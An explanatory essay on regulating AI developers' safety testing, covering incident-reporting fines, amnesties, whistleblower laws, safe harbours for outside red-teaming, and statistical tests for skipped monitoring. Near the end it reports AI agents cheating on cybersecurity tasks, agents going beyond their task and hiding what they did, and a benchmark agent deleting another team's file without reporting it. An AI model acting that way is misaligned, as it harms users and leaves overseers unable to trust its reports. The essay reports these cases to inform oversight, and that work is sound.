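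The fines differ even more than the duties. A developer with worldwide turnover of €20 billion risks a fine of up to €600 million in the EU, and up to $1 million for a first violation in either state. Neither state law counts each day an incident goes unreported as a separate violation. If a court treated an unreported incident as one violation, a developer in California would face no larger a fine for failing to report it for twenty years than for a few weeks. DuPont's theoretical maximum fine under a 1976 law was more than 180 times higher. Both states also require smaller developers of frontier models to report incidents, but only developers with revenue above $500 million face the fines.

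All three systems have reasonable grounds for secrecy. An incident report might teach an attacker how to repeat the incident, and developers may write more frankly if competitors can't read it. But secrecy also means outsiders couldn't help read the reports if a backlog built up. New York has partly prepared for a backlog by making large developers fund the office that will read the reports. Both states could publish a short version of each report after a fixed delay, with the dangerous details removed.

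### Fines or forgiveness for AI developers

Developers will already have years of AI test results when any new duty to report them takes effect. A legislature could threaten heavy fines for unreported results that surface later, or copy the 1991 program and let developers come forward at little cost.

EPA has run a permanent policy of this kind since 1995. A company that finds a violation through its own audits or compliance system, tells EPA within 21 days and corrects it, usually within 60 days, can avoid all of the punitive part of the fine. If it found the violation by chance, it can avoid 75 percent of that part. EPA may still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the rule. The policy excludes repeat offences, violations that caused serious harm, and anything the company found through monitoring that the law already required.

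Pfaff and Sanchirico found that most of the violations companies disclosed concerned paperwork. The exclusions are probably part of the reason, because a company with a serious violation often had little to gain from disclosing it. Drafters of an AI law would also have to choose whether to exclude serious cases. If they do, developers will mostly report missed deadlines, but if they don't, some developers will escape punishment for hiding real dangers.

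In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations under the policy if regulators had recently inspected them or taken action against them, and also if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), they found that facilities that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. Companies chose whether to disclose, so the better-run ones may have been the ones that came forward. Still, forgiveness seems to work best when companies think they might otherwise get caught. The 2008 result fits this, as does what happened in chemicals, where EPA launched its amnesty after a series of enforcement cases and reports rose again after it sued DuPont.

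Outsiders have little chance of finding an AI test result that a developer hasn't reported, so an amnesty from a regulator that has never inspected a developer's files would probably attract few serious confessions. Before offering one, the regulator should get the power to inspect test records and use it on at least a few developers.

AI developers may also have more to lose by confessing than chemical companies did. Under the 1991 program, companies paid $6,000 for each study they submitted late, and because EPA found it so hard to restrict existing chemicals, the study seldom led to anything more expensive. Under an evidence-triggered rule for AI, a confession could bring restrictions on the developer's main product. The symptom-checking company would still face restrictions costing it $40 million after admitting to a hidden result, so waiving the fine would persuade it to come forward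 only if it expected to lose more by staying silent. A legislature shouldn't waive the restrictions, which exist to protect people. It could give a developer that comes forward a short period to fix the problem under supervision, and lift the restrictions if the fix works.

The best arrangement is probably a single amnesty when the duty begins, followed by large daily fines that the regulator reduces for developers who report late but before anyone else finds out. The law should rule out a second amnesty, or developers will wait for it. The amount developers pay should rise with the number of late results, without a cap. The cap used in 1991 gave the biggest discount to the companies with the most unreported studies.

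The amnesty should also require more than the 1991 program did. Companies in that program listed only the studies they submitted, so EPA couldn't see which others they had reviewed and withheld. A developer should have to list every evaluation and internal investigation it reviewed, including those it considered harmless, and summarize each result in a sentence. The regulator could then pick some at random and ask for the full record.

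## Protecting employees and outside researchers who look for harm

A regulator that asks for a developer's full records can see only what staff wrote down, and company lawyers often advise staff to write less about risks.

### Why companies avoid written warnings

In an American lawsuit, each side can usually demand the other's relevant documents before trial. An email in which an engineer warns of a defect can become the best evidence that the company knew about it. Casper and colleagues quote a guide from the legal website FindLaw about an engineer who believes he is helping the company by telling his supervisor, but whose email may later implicate it. They also cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a 1981 California case, as a precedent for companies losing in court because of what their staff wrote.

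The case arose from a 1972 crash in which a stalled Ford Pinto caught fire after another car hit it from behind. The driver died, and Richard Grimshaw, her 13-year-old passenger, was severely burned. Jurors learned that Ford's own crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable. They also saw an internal report that recommended delaying protective parts for fuel tanks to save $20.9 million. They awarded Grimshaw $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut this to $3.5 million, which the appeal court upheld.

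To win punitive damages, the plaintiffs had to show that Ford had consciously disregarded the danger, so its tests and reports were important evidence. A carmaker that had never run the tests would have been harder to punish. But Ford could have avoided the damages by acting on what it knew, since the appeal court put the cost of making the tank much safer at $15.30 a car. The case supports fixing known faults more than it supports keeping quiet about them, though a lawyer who can't order the repair may still prefer that the company keep quiet.

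Two business groups, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, defend this kind of legal advice in *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026). They explain that lawyers correct drafts in which an employee presents a guess as the company's conclusion, or writes "this is negligence" without knowing the legal meaning of the term. These corrections are fair, because a careless phrase can mislead a jury. But tentative suspicions are what regulators most need to hear early, and employees who have learned to write only what the company is sure of will leave them out.

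Casper and colleagues would make documentation compulsory. Suppose an engineer at the symptom-checking company notices that the app tends to tell women with chest pain to wait. Today the company is safest if she mentions it in person and writes nothing down. If the law required a log of suspected dangers and what the company did about them, leaving this problem out would break the law. A court could also compare the log with those of rival companies. If the rivals had each recorded dozens of similar problems, the court could take an empty log as a sign that the company hadn't been careful.

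The comparison works only if some companies keep good records. If every company's lawyers give the same advice, all the logs will be equally uninformative. A law should therefore require the log to include the original observation, who made it, what tests followed and who decided to close the matter. It could also bar punitive damages for a danger that the company recorded, reported and fixed promptly. Such protection should probably be narrow, since pollution tended to rise under American self-audit laws that gave broad immunity.

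### The research Meta stopped

The best-documented recent cases of technology companies stopping or editing research involve Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. School districts and state governments have sued Meta over harm to young users, and the lawsuits have revealed many internal documents. Most claims about these documents are allegations by Meta's opponents, who choose which lines to quote.

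*Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief for six school districts, describes Project Mercury, an experiment Meta designed in late 2019 with the survey firm Nielsen. Meta planned to ask a random group of people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month, then compare them with people who carried on as usual. In pilot tests, people who gave up Facebook for a week reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves with others less.

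The districts say that Meta then halted the project, saying bad press about the company had biased the participants' answers. Nick Clegg, a senior executive, questioned whether that could explain the whole effect. Another employee worried about looking like a tobacco company that knew cigarettes were harmful and kept it quiet. In December 2020 Meta told the US Senate that it couldn't determine whether heavier use among teenage girls was correlated with depression or anxiety. The districts call this a lie, but they don't describe the pilot as a study of teenage girls, so Meta's answer may have been literally true while leaving out something senators would have wanted to know.

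Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed, according to a Reuters story reprinted by Carrier Management (2025). He also accused the plaintiffs of relying on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions". In *Allegations against Meta*, Morris reports Meta's fuller explanation, that people who already believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it.

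This is a real scientific problem. Random assignment makes the two groups similar at the start, but it can't stop people from knowing they have given up Facebook and expecting to feel better. That is a good reason to distrust a one-week pilot but not to abandon the question, since Meta could have asked participants about their expectations beforehand and checked whether people without strong views improved too.

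Meta did take part in a much larger study soon afterwards. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues worked with the company on experiments before the 2020 US election, and in 2025 they published the effects on users' moods. People who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.06 standard deviations better on a combined measure of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who left for only one. The effect is small, which gives some support to Meta's doubts about the pilot. The study also shows that an unwelcome result can be published when outside academics control the text of the papers. Still, Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, called the arrangement "independence by permission", because it depended on Meta's agreement, which the company could withhold next time.

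### Research that Meta narrowed or presented selectively

The school districts describe less drastic ways of limiting research. In 2018 Meta surveyed 20,000 American Facebook users about what it called problematic use, roughly meaning use that people felt unable to control and that harmed their sleep, work or relationships. It found severe problems in 3.1 percent and mild ones in 55 percent. According to the districts, Meta published the 3.1 percent as an upper bound and left out the mild cases. A 2019 survey of 42,000 people in several countries, with revised questions, gave a figure of 12.5 percent, which the districts say Meta never published. The higher figure partly reflects a different definition, so it doesn't show that the first was wrong, but the public could have judged that if Meta had released both.

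The same brief cites a witness who described the "sudden cancellation" of a 2022 project on checking users' ages. It also says that a 2023 study of 4,000 American teenagers began only after senior leaders had resolved a legal dispute about it. One employee objected to giving that study a catchy acronym because the name would make the study sound more interesting if it leaked.

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Meta product manager, gave Congress and the press the company's internal research on teenagers and Instagram. Meta responded by publishing the slides with notes that played down the findings. Some of the researchers complained privately that the company was making them look incompetent. Researchers who see this happen may choose safer subjects, even if management never tells them to.

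In August 2026 lawyers for 29 states accused Meta of covering up research that showed Instagram was addictive for teenagers (Kerr, 2026, *Meta accused of covering up research on teen social media addiction*). Meta says it has a long history of protecting its youngest users (Associated Press, 2026, *Meta defends its child safety efforts*). Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that it was "news to me" that employees had limited his exposure to data on teen safety (Bell, 2026, *Adam Mosseri says it's 'news to me'*). If they did, a rule that applies only when senior managers know about a danger would have rewarded this. A legislature can close this gap by treating anything an employee learns at work as known to the company.

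More documents came out in October 2026. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reports that Meta rebuffed internal efforts to study teenagers' health and set a goal of getting academics to "disavow" Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who blames social media for worsening mental health. O'Connor (2026), in *What is design bias in science, and why is Meta doing it?*, was more troubled by what she reads as explicit plans to influence how studies were designed. A company can favour a design that is likely to find little harm, then publish everything honestly. Protecting whistleblowers does little to prevent this, because employees would have nothing to leak except the company's reasons for choosing the design.

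### The courts disagree about the lawyers' advice

In October 2025 a judge made a finding about how Meta's lawyers had treated the company's research. The District of Columbia was suing Meta and wanted four documents in which researchers discussed legal advice. Such advice is normally confidential, even in court, unless the client sought it to commit a crime, a fraud or similar misconduct.

D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* describes the four documents, from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta was already facing lawsuits. In two, researchers relayed advice to remove parts of their work showing that Meta knew teenagers' stage of development made them vulnerable, because government investigators could use those parts. In the third, researchers discussed lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research into harm to teenagers'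 mental health. The fourth concerned a presentation to executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content.

Judge Yvonne Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed advice to obscure its liability. She ordered Meta to hand over the documents but did not decide whether it had in fact followed the advice. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

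In January 2026 two California courts considered the same four documents and refused to apply the exception. The federal court had sworn statements from employees and found that versions of the research from before and after the advice still existed. According to U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, the state court in Los Angeles went further, holding that a lawyer's advice about the direction of future research, how to describe the findings and whether to publish them remains confidential, provided the company doesn't destroy evidence or conceal it in litigation. In July the District's appeal court declined to overturn Williams's ruling because it found no "clear and indisputable" error, according to U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026). That test is hard to meet, so the refusal doesn't settle which court was right.

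In May 2026, a federal magistrate judge required Meta to produce the original version of a set of slides that its lawyers had wanted to change, but let the lawyers' messages stay confidential (Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026)). This seems sensible, since investigators need the research more than the legal advice. But the decision does not help them when a lawyer persuades a company not to start a study, because there is no original to produce and, under the Los Angeles ruling, the advice stays secret.

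A law could require companies to keep every version of every safety study. When a company stops a study, it should also have to record the scientific or practical reason in a document that isn't legal advice. Meta's explanation of why it ended Project Mercury would be much easier to assess if the company had written down the flaws in the method and what it would take to correct them.

### What AI developers' own researchers have described

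There is less public evidence about AI research teams, and much of it comes from people who have left. In the best-known dispute, in 2020, Google told Timnit Gebru, co-lead of its AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or remove the Google authors' names. Google admits asking for the withdrawal. Jeff Dean, its head of AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work and didn't meet the company's standards. Gebru considered the demand censorship and says Google fired her, while Google says it accepted her resignation.

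WIRED reported in December 2025, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on AI's economic harms, including harm to jobs. Tom Cunningham, an economist who later joined METR and helped analyse OpenAI's loss figures, had reportedly told colleagues as he left OpenAI that his team was drifting from research towards advocacy. OpenAI responded to the allegations by saying that it had expanded its economic research. Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, told staff that the company should build solutions to hard problems as well as publish about them.

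Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for powerful AI, wrote when he left in 2024 that the company's limits on publication had become too much for him. He said that he had helped write them and that some limits were reasonable in industry. Current and former Google DeepMind researchers told the Financial Times in 2025 that publishing had become harder there. They said the company had blocked a paper about a weakness in ChatGPT because it might look hostile. A person close to DeepMind denied that the company blocks papers on security flaws.

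These accounts show that managers decide which research the public sees, and that rivalry and publicity can influence the decision. They do not establish that an AI developer hid proof of a serious danger. Companies normally review papers before publication, and an AI developer has good reason to withhold instructions for misusing its model. But reviewers can use the same power to withhold embarrassing results, and outsiders cannot tell from the lack of publication which has happened.

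Until May 2024, employees leaving OpenAI risked losing shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who doubted that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign, although his shares were worth about $1.7 million and made up most of his family's wealth. After Vox revealed the terms, Sam Altman said he was embarrassed and hadn't known about them. OpenAI admitted that its exit paperwork was wrong, released former employees from the promise and said it would not take back their shares.

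### Legal protection for employees who speak out

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report that their employer has broken the law, which leaves a gap in AI, where many dangerous practices may be legal. California's SB 53 and New York's general employment law also protect some reports of legal conduct. The EU's AI Act extends an existing whistleblower directive to cover breaches of the Act. The main federal proposal in the United States is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with bipartisan support.

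| | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom | Does a lawful danger count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Breaches of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk | The attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | Yes, if the risk is catastrophic |
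| New York, Labor Law section 740 | Current and former employees, and individual contractors | Breaches of any law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or a public body | Yes |
| EU, AI Act and whistleblower directive | Current and former workers, contractors, job applicants and others with a work connection | Breaches of the AI Act and many other EU laws | The employer or the authorities, and sometimes the public | Only if the practice defeats the purpose of the rules |
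| US federal bill | Current and former employees, and contractors | Breaches of federal law, security weaknesses, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Federal officials, Congress or the employer | Yes |

SB 53's main weakness is its definition of an employee. It covers a safety tester but may not cover an engineer on another team who finds the same problem, and it doesn't cover contractors. California's general whistleblower law protects the engineer for reporting lawbreaking, but not for reporting a legal practice that seems dangerous, and it doesn't cover independent contractors either. SB 53 also counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could do enormous harm, so it wouldn't protect someone who revealed that a chatbot was slowly worsening its users' depression, though New York's wording probably would.

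The EU protects many more people, but generally only if they report a breach of the law. Ignoring a serious systemic risk will often be a breach, because the AI Act obliges developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce such risks. The Commission's AI Office opened an encrypted channel for anonymous reports in November 2025, but protection against retaliation for reports about the AI Act began only in August 2026. That protection may also be of little use to the many people who build these models in San Francisco under Californian contracts.

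European law is unusual in protecting some disclosures to the press. An employee can go public if the authorities don't act within three months (six in some cases), or if there is an imminent danger to the public. SB 53 doesn't protect anyone who goes to a journalist, but it requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and inform directors every quarter. If a covered employee shows that their report contributed to the company's decision to punish them, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway.

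Congress could give more people similar protection, but employees of AI companies can already use some federal laws. In 2024 whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements illegally discouraged staff from talking to regulators. The Commission can pay informants 10 to 30 percent of what it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. Casper and colleagues include such incentives in their list of measures. However, a reward of 30 percent of SB 53's maximum fine for one violation would be $300,000, far less than Kokotajlo was prepared to lose.

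Protecting whistleblowers can also encourage a company to report bad results, but it may not encourage the company to test. Suppose protection doubles the chance that someone exposes a result hidden by the symptom-checking company, from 30 to 60 percent. Hiding a bad result then costs an average of 2 + 0.3 × 0.6 × 100 = 20, so reporting, at 14, becomes cheaper. But not testing is the cheapest option, still costing only 6, because staff have no result to reveal.

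A company has less reason to avoid testing if its employees can safely reveal that it ignored warnings or refused to investigate. If such reports helped outsiders find the harm in an untested app more than 47 percent of the time, the company would do better to test. SB 53 protects an employee who reveals that a large developer skipped a test it had promised in its published framework. If the developer never promised the test, the employee must have reasonable cause to believe that there is a specific and substantial danger, which is hard to have when nobody has looked for one. EPA had much the same problem when it needed evidence of risk before it could order a test. A better law would protect any employee who reports that a developer has not investigated a named type of risk, even if the employee cannot show that the danger exists.

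### How terms of service deter outside testing

Outside researchers don't risk their jobs in the same way, but a developer can cut off their access. To find out whether a chatbot will help with a crime, a researcher has to ask it to, often hundreds of times in different words. Most developers' terms forbid this, and their automated systems can't easily distinguish a researcher from a criminal. If the developer closes the account halfway through, the researcher can't finish the study or repeat the result.

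In late 2023 the artist Reid Southen showed that the image generator Midjourney would produce near copies of frames from films. Midjourney banned him after he published his first results, and again when he opened another account. In 2021 Facebook similarly closed the accounts of New York University researchers whose volunteers were collecting the political advertisements they saw on the site. Facebook said an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission required it to protect users' privacy. The agency publicly replied that the agreement allowed exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest.

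Lawsuits are rarer than bans but more frightening. American laws against computer hacking and against breaking digital locks on copyrighted works are broad enough to worry a researcher who gets around a model's safeguards. The Justice Department said in 2022 that it wouldn't prosecute good-faith security research under the hacking law. But a study of racial bias or harmful medical advice may not count as security research, and the policy doesn't stop a company from suing. In 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against a special exemption for research on generative AI, partly because the main obstacles were companies' terms and account bans, which copyright law couldn't remove.

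In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers remove these obstacles themselves by offering a safe harbour, which is a promise that people who meet stated conditions won't face punishment or a lawsuit. The legal part of the proposal is a promise not to sue people who test in good faith and follow the developer's rules for disclosing what they find. The technical part protects researchers' accounts. Developers could let a trusted body such as a university approve researchers in advance, or give banned researchers a prompt appeal with reasons. More than 350 researchers and others signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

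Researchers need protection from losing their accounts as well as from lawsuits, because a developer that promises not to sue can still hinder their work by closing an account. Longpre and colleagues found that Anthropic and Meta, which already promised not to sue security researchers, kept sole discretion over whether someone had acted in good faith and qualified for protection. A researcher whose results embarrassed the company would therefore have to rely on its goodwill. After reading a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its own promise to cover some academic research on model safety, though the limits remained unclear.

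The EU's Code of Practice has since gone further. Developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed its safety chapter, though Meta refused to sign the Code. Signatories agree to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, and not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing the models or publishing the results. The evaluators must not disrupt the service, misuse personal data or endanger the public, and developers generally can't delay publication for more than 30 working days. The promise covers work on systemic risks by evaluators whom the developer has accepted under its published criteria, so it wouldn't help a doctor who tests, without asking anyone, whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice about medicines.

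### Reporting a flaw that affects several developers

Researchers who find a flaw also need somewhere to report it. Software companies have accepted reports of security holes from strangers for decades, and many pay for them. In *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and colleagues argued that AI needs a similar system for a wider range of flaws, including bias and harmful advice. Researchers would submit a standard report giving the model version, the steps that produced the problem and who it might harm. Developers would run programmes to receive these reports and offer a safe harbour to those who send them. A central body would pass each report to every company the flaw might affect.

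The central body is the most novel part. It could warn all the developers privately about a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards and set a date for publication. Such a prompt often works on other models too, because developers use similar data and training methods. If a researcher tells only one developer, that developer might fix its own model in a week, but its competitors' models would stay exposed, and it would have no commercial reason to warn them. If the researcher publishes the prompt instead, everyone learns of the problem at once, including criminals.

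It would need money and staff to avoid a backlog like the one EPA has with chemical reports. Developers might also receive thousands of trivial complaints. A standard form helps them sort these, because reports without steps to reproduce the flaw can wait.

### Access to platforms' data in Europe

Safe harbours let outsiders test a product, but they don't give them data on how millions of people use it. The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to data from very large online platforms and search engines, which are those the Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Researchers have been able to apply for non-public data since October 2025. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. The project must concern systemic risks in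 the EU, such as harm to minors, and the researchers must publish their results free of charge.

Researchers apply to a national regulator, which decides whether to approve them and sends the platform a formal request. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes, and can do so only if it doesn't have the data or if handing it over would seriously endanger security or confidential information. If it asks for changes, it must propose another way of supplying what the researchers need, and the regulator decides. This puts them in a much stronger position than academics had in Meta's election project, because the company can't withdraw permission when it dislikes the question.

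The Act also lets qualified researchers collect public data without going through this procedure. In December 2025 the Commission fined the social network X €120 million, partly because its terms barred these researchers from collecting public data themselves. The fine shows that a regulator can override terms of service when a statute gives researchers a right to collect data. But that right is of little help in studying chatbots, because their conversations are private, and access to non-public data depends on whether the Commission has designated the service. In 2025 OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly users in the EU for ChatGPT's search feature, well above the threshold for designation. A developer that supplies models to other businesses may affect as many people without running any service that qualifies.

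### Misuse, privacy and trade secrets

Developers worry that criminals will claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbour protects only people who follow disclosure rules, and criminals are unlikely to report what they find. This argument is persuasive for lawsuits, because a court can look at what the person did afterwards. It is less persuasive for blocking accounts, because a developer has to decide whether to block someone before it knows what they will do. For the most dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, approval in advance is worth the delay. Researchers who test for bias or bad medical advice should not need permission, because someone who abused that freedom could do little harm.

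Privacy matters most when researchers want other people's conversations. Somebody who tests a model with invented questions from their own account exposes nobody, so a developer can't reasonably ban them on privacy grounds. For real conversations, a regulator can require researchers under the European rules to work on a secure system and take away only their results. That costs more and slows the work, but it is better than refusing access, particularly when the developer analyses the same conversations for its own purposes.

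Trade secrets are a weaker objection to testing than to inspection, because a tester sees only the answers that any customer could get. Inspecting training methods or unpublished evaluations can reveal much more, so a developer may fairly ask for confidentiality. The European procedure is a useful model because the company has to identify the secret and offer an alternative, and someone other than the company decides. Drafters should also state that evidence of danger to the public can't be a trade secret. Otherwise a developer could claim trade secrecy against both outside researchers and its own employees.

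## Telling when a firm has stopped looking

A firm that never looked for harm has no hidden study for an employee to leak or a researcher to request. But it may leave gaps that outsiders can see, such as days without measurements or a new model that wasn't given last year's tests. Many gaps have ordinary causes, such as broken instruments or outdated tests. Two studies of American air monitoring show how to tell when gaps are too convenient to be accidental.

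### Cleaner air on monitored days

The EPA uses monitor readings to decide whether each county meets national limits on particles in the air. If a county fails, its factories have to adopt stricter controls, and the federal government can withhold highway money. The EPA estimated in 1993 that a particle monitor cost about $41,000 a year to run every day and $21,000 to run one day in six. The agency let many sites choose the cheaper schedule, and it published the monitoring dates before each year began.

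Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used a NASA satellite to compare monitored and unmonitored days from 2001 to 2013 around 1,193 sites that were monitored one day in six. The satellite passed over at about 10:30 each morning and measured how much sunlight the particles in the air blocked. Weather and traffic don't follow a six-day cycle, so the air should have been equally dirty on all six days, but it was 1.6 percent dirtier on unmonitored days, roughly the difference between a weekday and a weekend.

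The gap was much larger than average where a county risked exceeding the annual limit. It exceeded 7 percent when the previous month's readings had been above that limit, and it was close to zero when they had been far below. Zou found no gap around monitors that ran every day, or around more than 800 sites that mostly followed the six-day calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. When a six-day monitor closed permanently, the gap there disappeared because pollution rose on the former monitoring days.

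Factories probably couldn't have arranged this among themselves, since they rarely see the previous month's readings. Local governments do see them and share the penalties. Zou examined 6,232 public warnings in which local agencies, expecting bad air, asked people to drive less and save energy. The agencies were about 10 percent more likely to issue a warning on a monitored day. That is only about 100 extra warnings, enough to show that some governments timed warnings to the monitoring schedule, but not how much of the pollution gap those governments caused.

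### Monitors that stop before bad air

Local agencies can also avoid recording high pollution by not measuring it. In September 2013, officials in New Jersey closed lanes leading to the George Washington Bridge as political revenge, causing huge traffic jams. A particle monitor on the roof of a Jersey City firehouse recorded nothing for 13 days around that time, its longest gap in a decade. The EPA blamed an equipment malfunction. EPA rules typically allow a monitor to miss up to a quarter of its required readings, and the agency generally ignores the missing days.

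Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, developed a test for whether gaps in monitoring tend to coincide with bad air. The test needs a record of when the monitor ran and a sign that officials expected pollution. For that sign, they used the alerts that local agencies issue from their own forecasts, often a day ahead.

Jersey City had 21 episodes of alerts between 2007 and 2014. Mu and colleagues calculated how often the monitor ran across these episodes on each day from 30 days before the start to 30 days after. It ran 88 percent of the time well away from an alert, and 10.1 percentage points less in the seven days centred on one. The largest drop, 28.6 points or about 33 percent, was on the alert day and the day before.

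They then checked how often chance would produce such a pattern. They replaced the real alerts with 21 random dates, each at least a month from any real alert, and recalculated the seven-day difference. They repeated this 5,000 times, and only 1.4 percent of the random sets gave a difference as large as the real one. This technique suits small samples because it doesn't assume the data follow a standard distribution.

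Mu and colleagues applied the same test to 1,359 monitors in 167 counties. At the usual cutoff of 5 percent, about 159 looked suspicious, compared with the 68 or so expected from luck alone. Fourteen metropolitan areas contained 60 percent of the suspicious monitors, including 23 of the 86 tested around Phoenix, while Chicago and Philadelphia had many monitors but very few suspicious ones. Within the same state, a monitor was 64 percent more likely to look suspicious if its county was violating the air standards. Since luck could account for roughly four in ten of the suspicious monitors, a regulator should treat the result as a reason to inspect rather than as proof of cheating.

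There are several innocent explanations:

- **Weather.** A storm might stop a monitor and also affect pollution. Mu and colleagues trained three kinds of machine-learning model to predict missing readings from the weather, and none did better than always guessing that the monitor would be running.
- **Overload.** Very dirty air might exceed what a monitor can measure. But particle monitors can measure at least 200 micrograms per cubic metre, and more than 99 percent of daily readings were below 100.
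- **Quality checks.** A failed check wipes out a long stretch of data, which wouldn't produce a brief drop around an alert.
- **Alerts that depend on the readings.** Forecasters use monitor data, so missing data might affect alerts. If monitors happened to miss dirty days, though, forecasters would see less pollution and issue fewer alerts, which is the opposite of the pattern.

EPA officials suggested instead that agencies might take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for a pollution episode. Mu and colleagues replied that the monitors then missed the peak. The maintenance could still have been well meant but badly timed, and checking that would require the maintenance logs. Either way, the readings make the air look cleaner than it was. Judging by nearby monitors, pollution exceeded the level of the annual limit on about 23 percent of the days that the suspicious fine-particle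 monitors missed.

### Looking for gaps in AI testing

A regulator could use the same method on an AI developer if it had a log of every safety test and the developer's own forecasts of how dangerous each model would be. Suppose a developer has released ten models and skipped its full cyberattack test on three of them, the same three that it had forecast would come close to the threshold for restrictions. There are 120 ways to pick three models from ten, so random skipping would hit exactly those three less than 1 percent of the time. If only two of the skipped models had worrying forecasts, the evidence would be weak, because random skipping would hit at least two of the three 18 percent of the time. The law would need to require a written forecast before each major training run, or developers could avoid the check by not making one.

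Without such records, outsiders rely on cruder signs. One is a test that appears in the safety report for one model and is missing from the next. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers its Preparedness Framework tracks. It had previously rated several models as a medium risk for persuasion, the highest level at which it then allowed release. OpenAI announced the change and said it would handle the problem through other rules, such as its restrictions on political campaigning. Developers also have good reason to retire a test that has become too easy. In its report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic called Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, "saturated" because the model passed nearly all of them. A dropped test is more suspicious if the developer doesn't replace it with a harder one.

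A developer can also keep a test but put little effort into it. When METR tested OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, METR had access for about three weeks before release and used only simple tools to help the model act as an agent. METR said more effort would probably have produced higher scores. A regulator can check for this by repeating part of a test with more attempts, more computing power and better tools. If the score keeps rising, the developer stopped too early.

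Effort in testing includes reading what the model did. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an experiment in which the security company Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks and audited every attempt. Under ordinary instructions, 37.1 percent of the passes involved cheating, such as finding a published solution online. The average pass rate was 41.5 percent, but models solved only 26.1 percent of tasks without cheating. Kouremetis points out that Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 gave its Cybench scores without an audit for cheating. A developer has no reason to want this kind of error, since it would make a model look more capable and so more dangerous. Still, an unaudited score is poor evidence that a model is either dangerous or safe.

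Results just below a threshold also deserve attention. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which would have put them in its High category. That July it began treating a new product, ChatGPT agent, as High. One near miss proves little, since a steadily improving model has to come close to the threshold before crossing it. A cluster of near misses across many models would be stronger evidence, like the readings that Gujarat's auditors placed just under the pollution limit. To find such a cluster, a regulator needs the scores and their margins of error, because a firm can report that a model is below the threshold without saying how far below.

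Regulators can also compare a developer's reports with what outsiders have found. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which AI agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent went beyond its task and took steps to hide what it had done. For each case, a regulator could check whether the developer's next safety report mentions the problem. The number of cases per developer is a bad measure, because a company that investigates thoroughly and publishes its findings will raise its own total.

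Falling spending would be the most direct sign, but developers generally don't publish what they spend on safety testing. Testing time is a rough substitute. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models, compared with several months for earlier ones. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. That is plausible, so a regulator should ask for staff hours and computing power as well as days. It should also ask for these figures by model, because a developer that doubles its releases on the same testing budget halves the average it spends on each one.

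### One test across many developers

Developers design their own tests, so their results are hard to compare. On 1 December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests that it runs in the same way on many companies' models. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. That benchmark covers 20 models and 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them.

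*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
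| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
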